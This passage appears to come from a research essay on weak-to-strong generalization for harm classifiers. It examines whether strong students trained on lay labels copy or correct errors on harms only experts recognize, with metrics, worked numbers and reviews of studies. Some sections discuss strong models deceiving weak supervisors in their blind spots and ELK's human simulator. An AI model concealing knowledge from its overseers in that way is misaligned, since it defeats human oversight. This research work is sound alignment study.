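The four trained versions should use the same number of requests, the same settings and the same amount of training. The amount of training matters a great deal. In the reward-modeling experiments of Burns and colleagues, when the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels was highest gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end.

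Longer training had the same effect in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study used small, older models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and a dataset of more and less harmful answers. With more passes through the weak labels, the students' accuracy moved toward the labeler's. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended up less accurate than its labeler, GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95%.

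A researcher could therefore get almost any result by choosing when to stop training. Using expert labels to choose also brings in knowledge the weak labeler is supposed to lack, which Burns and colleagues call "cheating". It is better to fix the stopping rule in advance, using held-out weak labels, and to save copies of the student during training. The copies show whether the student flagged the expert-only harms early in training but later stopped, which a single final score would not show.

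The student's probability of harm is worth recording along with its verdict. Suppose the weak-label version gives a request a 5% probability of being harmful and the removed-cases version gives it 45%. Both versions pass the request at a 50% threshold, so their verdicts don't show the effect of the wrong labels.

### Scoring expert-only harms separately

The test set needs expert labels even if the training set has none. For linear students, Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. The student outperforms a given labeler in one situation and does worse than that labeler in the other. Only the correct answers differ, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which situation a researcher is in.

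Suppose the test set has 10,000 requests, of which 100 are expert-only harms. The table gives the number of correct verdicts.

| | Ordinary requests (9,900) | Expert-only harms (100) | All requests (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labeler | 9,405 (95%) | 10 | 9,415 (94.15%) |
| Student with weak labels | 9,702 (98%) | 10 | 9,712 (97.12%) |
| Strong ceiling | 9,801 (99%) | 90 | 9,891 (98.91%) |
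| PGR | 0.75 | 0 | 0.62 |

The overall PGR is (97.12 − 94.15) / (98.91 − 94.15), or about 62%. On the ordinary requests alone it is 75%, and on the expert-only harms it is (10 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0%.

The overall PGR is an average of the other two, weighted by how much of the gap each group contributes. The ceiling gets 476 more requests right than the labeler, 396 of them ordinary and 80 expert-only, so the overall PGR is (396 × 0.75 + 80 × 0) / 476, or about 0.62. If the student had caught all 90 expert-only harms that the ceiling catches, it would have risen only to 0.79. With 10 expert-only harms in the test set instead of 100, and the same rates, correcting all of them rather than none would raise the overall PGR by about 2 percentage points.

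The PGR for a small group should also be reported with the raw counts. Here, each additional harm the student catches adds 1/80, or about 0.01, to the PGR. If the ceiling caught only 15 harms, each would add 1/5, so one lucky verdict would look like substantial progress.

The other versions help explain the loss of 80 harms between the ceiling and the student. Suppose the random-error version catches 85 harms and the removed-cases version catches 60. The first result means that the number of errors accounts for a loss of 5, and their concentration in the blind spot accounts for the other 75. The second means that 30 harms went undetected because the remaining labels did not draw out the student's knowledge, and 50 more because the wrong labels suppressed it. A developer with these results would address the wrong labels first. If the removed-cases version caught only 12, removing those labels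 would hardly help.

### Sampling error and false alarms

A sample of 100 harms leaves considerable uncertainty. If a student catches 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 6% to 17%. Even if the labeler's and the ceiling's scores were exact, the PGR could lie between about −0.06 and 0.09. A student that overrides none of the labeler's 90 errors could still have a true override rate of up to about 3%.

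Comparing two versions request by request is more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose the weak-label version catches 10 harms and the removed-cases version catches 20. On the totals alone, this difference is on the edge of what chance could produce. If the second version catches the same 10 and 10 more, all ten changes go in one direction, which would happen by chance in about 2 of 1,000 experiments. If it instead gains 15 and loses 5, a split that uneven would happen by chance in about 40 of 1,000. The researchers should publish the individual verdicts, because the totals are the same in both cases.

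These calculations assume that the requests are independent. A hundred requests about 20 substances are not independent, because a student that misjudges a substance will probably misjudge every request about it. The interval should then come from resampling whole substances, which will make it wider. Training also varies from run to run, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds.

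False alarms can make a student look better than it is. Suppose the ordinary requests include one benign twin for each harm, and the student in the example flags 10 of the harms and 8 of the twins. A second student, which has only learned to flag technical language more often, flags 40 harms and 38 twins but gives the same verdicts on everything else. Its PGR on expert-only harms is 30/80, or 0.375, which looks like real correction. But the two students have the same overall accuracy, and J, the share of harms flagged minus the share of twins flagged, is 0.02 for both.

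An individual override therefore counts as evidence of knowledge only if the student flags the harm and passes its twin. Some pairs will come out this way by luck, which the researchers can correct for by subtracting the pairs with the opposite result, where the student flags the twin and passes the harm. This difference, divided by the total number of pairs, is exactly J.

### Agreement with the labeler's errors

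A student can have a PGR of zero on the expert-only harms without having copied its labeler. In the example, each catches 10 harms, but not necessarily the same 10. A more direct measure of copying is the share of the labeler's errors that the student repeats. If both catch the same 10 harms, the student repeats all 90 errors. If they catch entirely different harms, the student repeats 80 of the errors, corrects the other 10, and misses the 10 harms that the labeler caught.

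Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with its labeler, both over all requests and over the labeler's mistakes alone. A student that was always right would agree with its labeler as often as the labeler was right. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy, so the students must have repeated some of the labeler's errors. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate.

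Some shared errors have nothing to do with training. Two models may both miss a harm because it is hard, or because they learned from similar text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues adjust for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. They start from an existing measure called error consistency. If two judges with accuracies a and b make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of yes-or-no questions:

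expected = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The labeler and the student are each right on 10 of the 100 expert-only harms, so the expected agreement is 0.01 + 0.81, or 82%. Observed agreement is 100% and k is 1 if they catch the same 10 harms, but agreement is 80% and k is −0.11 if they catch entirely different ones. The share of the labeler's errors that the student repeats changes much less, from 100% to 89%.

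The correction can also hide copying, because k measures how closely the student follows the labeler's individual verdicts and can miss a general rule the student has learned from them. Suppose the student has learned from its labels that every technical request is permissible, and passes all 100 harms. It repeats all of the labeler's errors, but k is 0 because its verdict is the same whether the labeler passed a harm or flagged it.

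The other versions of the student provide a better baseline. If the untrained version already passed 30 of the 90 harms that the labeler missed, and the weak-label version passes all 90, training accounts for at most 60 of the shared errors. This baseline matters most when the labeler is a model. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models improved. They also found, across 12 pairs of models, that students gained more from weak labels on tasks where the student and labeler differed more.

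### A metric for cases where the labeler is unsure

Another measure uses the confidence of both models and needs no strong ceiling. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, look for cases where the student is confidently wrong while the labeler is undecided. Each test item is a pair of answers, of which people preferred one. A model's confidence C, between 0 and 1, depends on how much more probable the model finds the preferred answer than the rejected one. Above 0.5 the model ranks the pair correctly. The score is a share of the student's errors:

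blind-spot deception = (student errors with C(student) < 0.5 − τ and |C(labeler) − 0.5| < τ) / (all student errors)

With the threshold τ set to 0.25, the student's confidence in the right answer must be below 0.25 and the labeler's between 0.25 and 0.75. Osooli and colleagues acknowledge that the score, despite its name, is not evidence of an intention to deceive.

They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the labeler and one with 8 billion as the student, on two harmlessness datasets. The labeler learned from human labels, and the student then learned from the labeler's verdicts. Each was trained by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which makes four pipelines. The third column of the table gives their blind-spot score as a percentage. The last column covers only cases where the labeler is confidently wrong. It is calculated by subtracting the blind-spot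 score from a broader score in their supplement that also includes those cases.

| Dataset | Training of labeler, then student | Student confidently wrong, labeler unsure | Student and labeler both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning, fine-tuning | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning, reinforcement | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement, fine-tuning | 0.6 | 2.0 |
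| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement, reinforcement | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning, fine-tuning | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning, reinforcement | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement, fine-tuning | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement, reinforcement | 7.3 | 22.7 |

On both datasets, the student with the highest blind-spot score was trained by reinforcement learning. Its labeler was also trained by reinforcement learning in the PKU-SafeRLHF case, but was fine-tuned in the HH-RLHF case. Osooli and colleagues conclude that blind-spot errors depend on both the student and where the labeler is uncertain.

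They also looked for a warning sign, and the best was the variance of the student's confidence when they repeated the labeling. Its rank correlation with the blind-spot score was 0.93 across the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. But eight settings are very few, and each variance came from only three repetitions. The students also ranked between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs wrongly, which is about what guessing would give.

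For expert-only harms, the main problem with the blind-spot score is that Osooli and colleagues use "blind spot" for cases where the labeler is unsure. A layperson who reads a dry question about a laboratory preparation will call it harmless with complete confidence. If the student also confidently calls harmless all 90 harms that such a labeler missed, the blind-spot score counts none of them.

The last column of the table is closer to a suitable measure for this test. Its values are larger than those in the column beside it in six of the eight settings, and on HH-RLHF it changes which pipeline looks worst. But it counts every confident error the two models share, whatever the cause. To use the idea here, researchers would ask laypeople how sure they are of each label, then count the student's errors on expert-only harms separately for confident and hesitant labels.

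### Existing experiments on harmlessness

Weak-to-strong experiments on harmlessness have so far dealt mainly with harms that need no special training to recognize. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024), the smallest GPT-2 model labeled prompts as safe or unsafe to train the next larger one. The unsafe prompts came from two general safety collections, including AdvBench, whose prompts are openly harmful, and ChatGPT wrote additional safe ones. The labeler scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a PGR of 0.18. The labeler and the student both failed to recognize the danger in the one unsafe prompt that Ye and colleagues describe in detail, and both answered the prompt.

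Their second task was to continue a text without toxic language. The labeler's average toxicity was 0.259, the student's 0.222 and the ceiling's 0.200, so the student recovered 63% of the gap. (The paper prints 0.373, which is the share that remained.)

Yao and colleagues ran their GPT-2 and Pythia experiments on pairs of answers from CAI-Harmless, another general dataset. Their smallest labelers were right on more than 90% of the pairs, which left few errors for a student to correct.

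*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the question of expert-only harm, because it separates the cases the student knows from those the labeler knows. Its experiments used CAI-Harmless and models from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, plus some larger Llama models. A model "knows" a case if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a confidence of at least 0.75. The cases the labeler doesn't know therefore include those where it is confidently wrong, which the blind-spot score leaves out.

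Yang and colleagues trained each student once on weak harmlessness labels alone and once with a competing goal, which was either an explicit reward for harmful judgments or 4,000 examples of helpful answers. They then took the cases the student got right without the competing goal but wrong with it, and calculated the share that the student knew and the labeler didn't. In the reward-modeling experiments, this share was around 0.2 or higher, and with the weakest labeler it sometimes exceeded 0.5. It grew as the gap between the student and the labeler widened, and it grew faster than the number of cases that went from right to wrong.

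They interpret this as strong models deceiving weak ones by misbehaving where the labeler can't tell. A simpler explanation is that the labels there gave the least protection against a competing goal. If the labels in some area are mostly wrong or uncertain, a competing goal will change the student's verdicts there first, even if the student knows nothing about its labeler.

Yang and colleagues' results without a competing goal are more directly relevant to copying. Among cases that a student got right after training on correct labels but wrong after training on weak ones, the share that only the student knew again rose with the gap between the models. They acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels, which may be more common among cases that a stronger student knows. A study of copying needs to measure the effect of wrong labels, and a removed-cases version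 would help to isolate it.

They tried something similar in the experiments with helpfulness data, training students only on weak labels that were both correct and confident. The deception scores did not improve, so wrong labels were not the only cause, and removing them may not be enough when the student is also learning to be helpful. Since developers normally train for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the five versions are worth running with and without helpfulness data.

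None of these experiments can show this kind of override, because they treat the preferences or labels in a general dataset as correct. If the people or models behind those labels missed a hidden danger, a student that noticed it would lose points. Research with specialist content has addressed other questions. For example, *DC-W2S* (2026) trains models on imperfect labels for biological reasoning, but the labels concern whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it is dangerous.

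No published experiment appears to have trained a strong student on labels from someone who misses harms that only experts can see, and then compared the student's judgments of such harms with specialists' verdicts.

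## When the student copies the labeler's errors and when it corrects them

Without a direct test of expert-only harm, any prediction has to rest on theory and on experiments with other kinds of error. Large pretrained models often don't learn the mistakes in their training labels, but they learn some mistakes almost perfectly. The outcome depends largely on whether the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn.

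### Why a student might correct its labeler

Larger students seem better at resisting their labeler's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on language tasks, larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes, both in their verdicts and in the probabilities they gave. In chess and reward modeling, larger students also agreed less with the labeler overall.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. A student can also outperform its labeler even if its pretraining included no examples of the judgment in question. In another of their experiments, the students were DINO image models, which had been pretrained on unlabeled images, and the labeler was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A linear classifier built on the larger DINO model and trained on AlexNet's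 labels reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with correct labels, for a PGR of about 0.42. The smaller DINO model had a PGR of about 0.58. A language model may be in a similar position with expert-only harm, since it could have learned chemistry from textbooks without reading a chemist's verdict on a suspicious request.

Yao and colleagues (2026) theorize that pretraining helps by giving the student a better starting point. They represent the correct rule and the labeler's rule as two directions, at an angle to each other, in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one, and in their model it hardly gets closer even with correct labels. If pretraining starts the student close enough to the correct direction, the pull toward the correct rule is stronger than the distortion from the labeler's bias, and the student can become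 more accurate than its labeler.

How close the student can get depends on that distortion. The bound on its final squared distance from the correct rule includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ bounds the distortion and μ is the strength of the pull, so doubling φ makes this term four times as large. The proof guarantees success only from starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the model's activation function. In simulations, starting points about 50 degrees away were sometimes close enough.

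To check the theory, Yao and colleagues took hundreds of snapshots of two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, at different stages of pretraining. They trained each snapshot on harmlessness or helpfulness labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154 snapshots failed to beat the labeler. Later snapshots beat it, and then their accuracy leveled off. For Pythia, the accuracy of a linear probe on a snapshot explained about 90% of the variation in how well that snapshot did on harmlessness after this training.

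These results suggest that a student with a good grasp of chemistry is more likely to resist wrong labels. But the theory treats pretraining as finding the single strongest direction in idealized data, which is far simpler than what a language model learns. It also bounds only the student's average distance from the correct rule, so the student could be very close on average and still accept every response whose harm only an expert can see.

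In other simplified models the improvement can be large. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can improve with more data at the best possible rate even when its labeler doesn't improve at all. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the labeler's, so that halving the labeler's error would cut the student's to a quarter. In both models, though, the labeler is the same kind of learner as the student, while a person who has never studied chemistry has a different kind of limitation.

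### Why a student might copy its labeler

There is less reason to expect the student to correct the labeler's mistakes when those mistakes are easy to predict. A model pretrained on human writing can probably predict a layperson's mistakes about chemistry easily.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describe the danger with a thought experiment. A model predicts what a camera will show. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine whatever is happening. The model may have information about the tampering that a person looking at the picture lacks. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

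Two very different models could fit the labels people provide. An honest model translates what it knows into an answer, while a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the camera image. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as filling in the unseen facts the way a human would. According to *ELK Proposal*, a forum post about a version of the problem where a camera guards a diamond, both models achieve the lowest possible training loss because both answer every training question correctly. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is also much simpler and faster than the honest model, which could make training more likely to produce the simulator.

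Weak harmlessness labels make this problem worse. In the thought experiment, the training labels are correct, so the honest model and the human simulator fit them equally well. But a lay labeler marks some dangerous chemistry requests as permissible. Training then penalizes an honest student for flagging those requests but doesn't penalize a human simulator for permitting them, so the simulator has the lower training loss.

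Weak labels can also make a model worse at something it could already do. The models that Burns and colleagues used were pretrained on data that included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. After fine-tuning on moves chosen by a much weaker labeler, some of the models solved fewer puzzles than they had before.

For a given chess labeler, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap, even though they agreed with the labeler less. This can happen in chess because a student that rejects a bad move can choose another bad one, whereas rejecting a wrong yes-or-no verdict on harm always gives the right answer.

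### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues directly tested how the pattern of the labeler's errors affects the student. The first of their three experiments used the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for questions from SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The labeler was a linear probe that could use only some of these features. The student was a linear probe that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the labeler exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The labeler learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled 13,000 more for the student.

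The student did little better than its labeler. It agreed with the labeler considerably more often than the labeler was right, so it had learned many of the labeler's mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data were limited and the training method mildly penalized large weights.

Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was as accurate as the labeler's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% are still right in any large group of similar questions, so the rule that fits the labels best is the correct one.

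A third version combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a probe with 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to that of the probe's original labels, which means training removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones. A lay labeler who is sometimes careless makes both kinds of error. A student trained on those labels could correct the careless errors, gain several points of accuracy and still have the labeler's whole blind spot.

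The second experiment compared six patterns of error on language datasets. In every case the number of wrong labels matched that of a small model. The errors were either the small model's own, or they fell on:

- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples where the strong ceiling was least confident
- the examples where the strong ceiling was most confidently correct

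Students trained on equally accurate labels got very different results depending on which labels were wrong. When the errors came from a small model, students often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. They learned the mistakes much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

The last pattern is the closest to expert-only harm, because the labels are wrong exactly where the strong model knows the answer. Burns and colleagues plot the results for each dataset but don't discuss this pattern separately. The resemblance is limited because the examples a model is surest of are probably easy, whereas recognizing an expert-only harm may take several steps of chemical reasoning. Burns and colleagues also flip labels in both directions, while a layperson's errors on these harms all go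 toward "permissible".

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the labeler's verdict to every prompt and asking what the model thought. The average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a loss term that encourages confident disagreement had raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but raised it to only 0.046 in this experiment.

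Real requests don't include the labeler's verdict, but if a strong model can predict from the wording that a layperson would see nothing wrong, it has nearly the same information.

### How more knowledge can lead to more copying

A small calculation shows why a student that knows more might do worse. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 plain harms, which any layperson would recognize, and 100 expert-only harms. The lay labeler marks 95% of the plain harms and 10% of the expert-only harms as harmful.

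One student recognizes all 1,100 requests as harmful and treats them as a single group. The labeler marked 960 of them (87%) as harmful, so the student gives each request an 87% probability of being harmful and flags them all, including the 90 expert-only harms that the labeler marked as harmless.

Another student with the same knowledge of chemistry can also identify which harms a layperson would miss, so it can split the group in two and give each part its own probability.

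| | Requests | Labeled harmful | Probability from the first student | Probability from the second student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harms | 1,000 | 950 | 87.3% | 95% |
| Expert-only harms | 100 | 10 | 87.3% | 10% |
| Total log loss | | | 419.3 nats | 231.0 nats |

Training usually minimizes log loss, the sum of −ln(p) over all the labels, where p is the probability the student gave to the label it saw. The first student's loss is 960 × 0.136 + 140 × 2.061, or about 419 nats. The second student's is 198.5 nats on the plain harms plus 32.5 on the expert-only harms, or 231 nats. Splitting the group lowers the loss by about 188 nats, so training favors the second student, which passes all 100 expert-only harms.

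A student with less knowledge of chemistry would also pass the expert-only harms, for a different reason. Suppose it can't distinguish the 100 expert-only harms from 1,000 harmless technical questions, 2% of which the labeler marks as harmful. It then treats all 1,100 requests as one group. Only 30 of them, or 2.7%, are labeled harmful, so it passes them all.

Greater knowledge can therefore make the student more likely to correct the labeler's errors or more likely to copy them. Learning chemistry lets the student group the dangerous request with other harms, which favors correction. If it also learns what laypeople overlook, it can separate the request from those harms again, which favors copying. Successive generations of a model could get better at correcting these errors and then get worse.

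The second kind of knowledge may require only a simple rule. A student could give a request one point for danger, subtract one for technical language, and flag it if the total is above one half. This rule flags the plain harms and passes the harmless requests and all the technical ones, as the layperson mostly does. Even a linear classifier could learn it if the model's features include danger and technical language.

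However, the incentive to split is small compared with everything else in the training data. In a set of 10,000 requests, a saving of 188 nats is 0.019 nats per request. With 10 expert-only harms instead of 100, the total saving falls to about 23 nats, and the student has far fewer examples to learn the exception from. A student may therefore be slower to copy the labeler's errors on rare harms.

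### Disagreement with the labels

In a result from 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to how far it departs from its labels. They call this departure the misfit. Under their assumptions:

student's error ≤ labeler's error − misfit

The labeler's error, the student's error and the misfit between the student's predictions and the labels are all mean squared differences. If the labeler's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the student fits the labels perfectly, the misfit is 0 and the student's error equals the labeler's.

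The proof is geometric. The rules the student can learn form a convex set, meaning any average of two rules in the set is also in the set. Training finds the rule in the set closest to the labels. If the correct rule is also in the set, the lines from the student's rule to the labels and to the correct rule meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the labels to the correct rule is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

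The set is convex if developers train only the last linear layer of a language model, but generally not if they fine-tune the whole network. The theorem also assumes squared error, but developers normally train classifiers on log loss. Li and Cai note that later work extends the result beyond squared error. The theorem also requires that the student can represent the correct rule and finds the best fit to the labels. Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker version, with additional error terms, for a student that can only approximate the correct rule and has limited data. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain closely matched the misfit.

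The inequality's main limitation for expert-only harms is that it applies to an average over all requests, so a student could satisfy it and still copy all of the labeler's errors on these harms.

### Correct labels on similar requests

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student corrects wrong labels. The main idea is that many mislabeled cases should have correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the student usually gives neighbors the same verdict, it can't reproduce the wrong labels without getting many of the correctly labeled neighbors wrong.

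Their theorem applies to a group of cases that share the same correct answer. The labeler must be wrong on a share α of the group that is below one half. The number c measures how well the correctly labeled cases connect to the mislabeled ones, with values near 1 meaning very well. If some further conditions hold, then:

student's error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] × unstable share + disagreement with labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

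The unstable share is the proportion of cases where the student gives at least one neighbor a different verdict. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that usually, but not always, give neighbors the same verdict, which is more realistic for language models.

As in the calculation above, the choice of group matters. The theorem can apply to all 1,100 harms together, where α is 140/1,100, or 12.7%, but not to the expert-only harms alone, where α is 90%. Even for the whole group, the guarantee is not very strong. If a student flags every harm and is completely stable, and c is close to 1, the limit on its error is 0.127 + 0.127 × (−0.5), or about 6.4%. The theorem would therefore allow this student about 70 errors, enough to cover most of the expert-only harms, even though it makes none.

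The condition about neighbors is more informative, because it suggests which expert-only harms a student is likely to correct. A paraphrase of the request to purify a controlled drug could replace the systematic name with the street name. A layperson would flag that version, so the mislabeled request has a correctly labeled neighbor. No paraphrase would lead a layperson to flag the routine reaction whose product is mainly used to make a chemical weapon, or the nephew's affectionate messages to his aunt. The student therefore seems more likely to override the label when an obscure name conceals the danger than when the danger lies in a harmless-looking step or in an effect on a person.

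Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews. The labeler simply counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The results differed between positive and negative reviews:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured connection (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
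| Theoretical limit on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's worst error in five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The same student corrected most of the labeler's errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. Lang and colleagues also point out that a student that only counts words could fit these labels perfectly by relying on the same two words as the labeler, and would then correct nothing.

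This was a small experiment with a frozen language model, and the researchers could only estimate c with a heuristic. Fully fine-tuned models usually give paraphrases the same verdict, but they may not when laypeople judge the paraphrases differently. For example, a student that predicts the layperson's verdict would flag a chemical's street name and pass its systematic name.

### Errors the student can represent

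Li and Cai's result on inherited errors makes the two effects of the student's capacity precise. In their two-dimensional example, the student can represent only the first direction. Part of the correct rule lies in the second, which alone gives the student a squared error of 2. The weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both situations compared, with 4 in one direction and 1 in the other.

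Suppose the supervisors' error of 5 is made up of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student can represent only one of those directions. Training filters out the error in the direction that the student can't represent, and the student inherits the rest on top of its own error of 2. If the 4 is filtered out, the student's total error is 2 + 1 = 3. If the 1 is filtered out, its total error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors' 5.

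If the student gains the second direction, it can represent the whole correct rule and also all of the supervisors' errors, so the same formula gives an error of 5 in both situations. The added capacity raises the student's error from 3 to 5 in the first situation and lowers it from 6 to 5 in the second.

Li and Cai assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. This covers a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model, even with early stopping, as long as the settings don't depend on the labels. They state that nonlinear fine-tuning breaks the linearity assumption, so the result is only a guide for a fully fine-tuned language model.

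Summarizing earlier theory, Uzunoğlu and colleagues write that a student can also fall short when the weak labels contain no information about some of the features that matter. A layperson's labels contain almost no information about which reactions are dangerous, so a student could fail this way even if none of the labels it saw were wrong. The removed-cases version of the student is meant to detect this failure.

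The number of labels also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2026 analysis of student size and training data, finds that how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, the student's features or its weakly labeled examples. Collecting more lay labels could therefore remove a limit that kept the student from learning the labeler's mistakes.

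### Patterned and random errors in recent models

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared patterned and random errors in the training labels of Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that sorts messages such as support tickets. They trained it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 others. For random errors, they replaced some of the correct labels with any other option. For patterned errors, whenever they replaced a given answer, they used the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose.

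| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | |
| 10% random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20% random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40% random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20% patterned | 79.4% | −7.4 |

Patterned errors did more than twice as much damage as random errors at the same rate, and nearly as much as random errors at twice the rate. Khan and Misri ran each noisy version only once, on synthetic messages. They also chose the tempting options partly from the test examples, which may exaggerate the damage. Because the patterned errors were both concentrated on one option and plausible, the experiment can't show which property caused the damage.

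Expert-only harm should be a harder case. In this experiment about 80% of the labels for each answer were still correct, so a student that learned the most common label would have been right. Among the expert-only harms in the calculation above, only 10% of the labels are correct.

Khan and Misri also trained a simple word-counting classifier on the same labels, and its performance fell further as the wrong labels approached a majority. With 20% of the labels wrong, it lost 6.9 points to random errors and 10.1 to patterned ones. With 40% wrong, it lost 19.5 and 35.1 points, respectively.

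### The effect of longer training

Students often correct their labeler's errors early in training and copy them later. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning would make the student imitate its labeler perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. A student beats its labeler only because training ends before that point.

Theoretical work suggests that the length of training affects whether a student corrects its labeler's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied small image-processing networks and found that when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early on, but training for too long can then make it worse. In the networks that Oliveira and Paquette analyzed, the stopping time helps determine whether the student improves on its labeler. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues with 2,000 training steps, students with a good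 starting point soon beat the labeler and leveled off, and then their error slowly rose back toward the labeler's.

A developer without expert labels can't easily tell when to stop training. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels was highest gave only about a third of the gain from stopping at the ideal point.

Early stopping may also help less with expert-only harm than on average. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than they learned a small model's errors, and "technical requests are permissible" may be about as easy to learn as a rule about length. But expert-only harms are rare and contribute little to the total loss, so the student should learn the labeler's errors on them more slowly.

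Copied errors can also grow if a developer uses the student to label data for the next model. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, 2025) repeatedly trained small models on their own answers to increasingly hard problems. Models that began with 16-digit addition learned to add 100-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order. In multiplication and maze solving, errors built up from round to round, and the method failed unless the researchers filtered the answers.

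With harmlessness labels, a second round of training, using the student's labels, would make either outcome more extreme. The lay labeler marked 10 of the 100 expert-only harms as harmful. A student that gives each of them a 10% probability of being harmful passes all 100, so the next model would be trained on no correct labels for such requests. If the student instead treats all harms as one group, it flags all 100, and the next model's labels for these requests would all be correct.

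## Telling lost knowledge from knowledge the student no longer uses

If a student could identify the controlled drug before training on weak labels but judges the request harmless afterwards, it may have lost that knowledge or may no longer use it. The right fix depends on which happened.

A student that still has the knowledge but doesn't use it may need only a modest number of expert labels, because it can apply the lesson to dangerous substances that those labels don't cover. If the knowledge is gone, the same labels will help with the substances they cover and few others. The developer would then do better to return to an earlier copy of the student or teach it the chemistry again. Unused knowledge can also help before the student is repaired, since a monitor that reads the student's internal states could flag requests that the student would let through.

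A student could also keep the fact but stop treating it as a reason for concern, so a test should check knowledge of the fact and judgment of harm separately.

### How quickly training erases knowledge

During fine-tuning, a model can stop using knowledge long before it loses that knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only some of its rules (half in the main experiment). The models soon stopped producing sequences with the omitted rules. But they could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a text, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

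The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Tripling it sped up the change in behavior about threefold and the loss of understanding about ninefold. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise that accumulates over the training steps and gradually alters the model even when nothing pushes it to forget.

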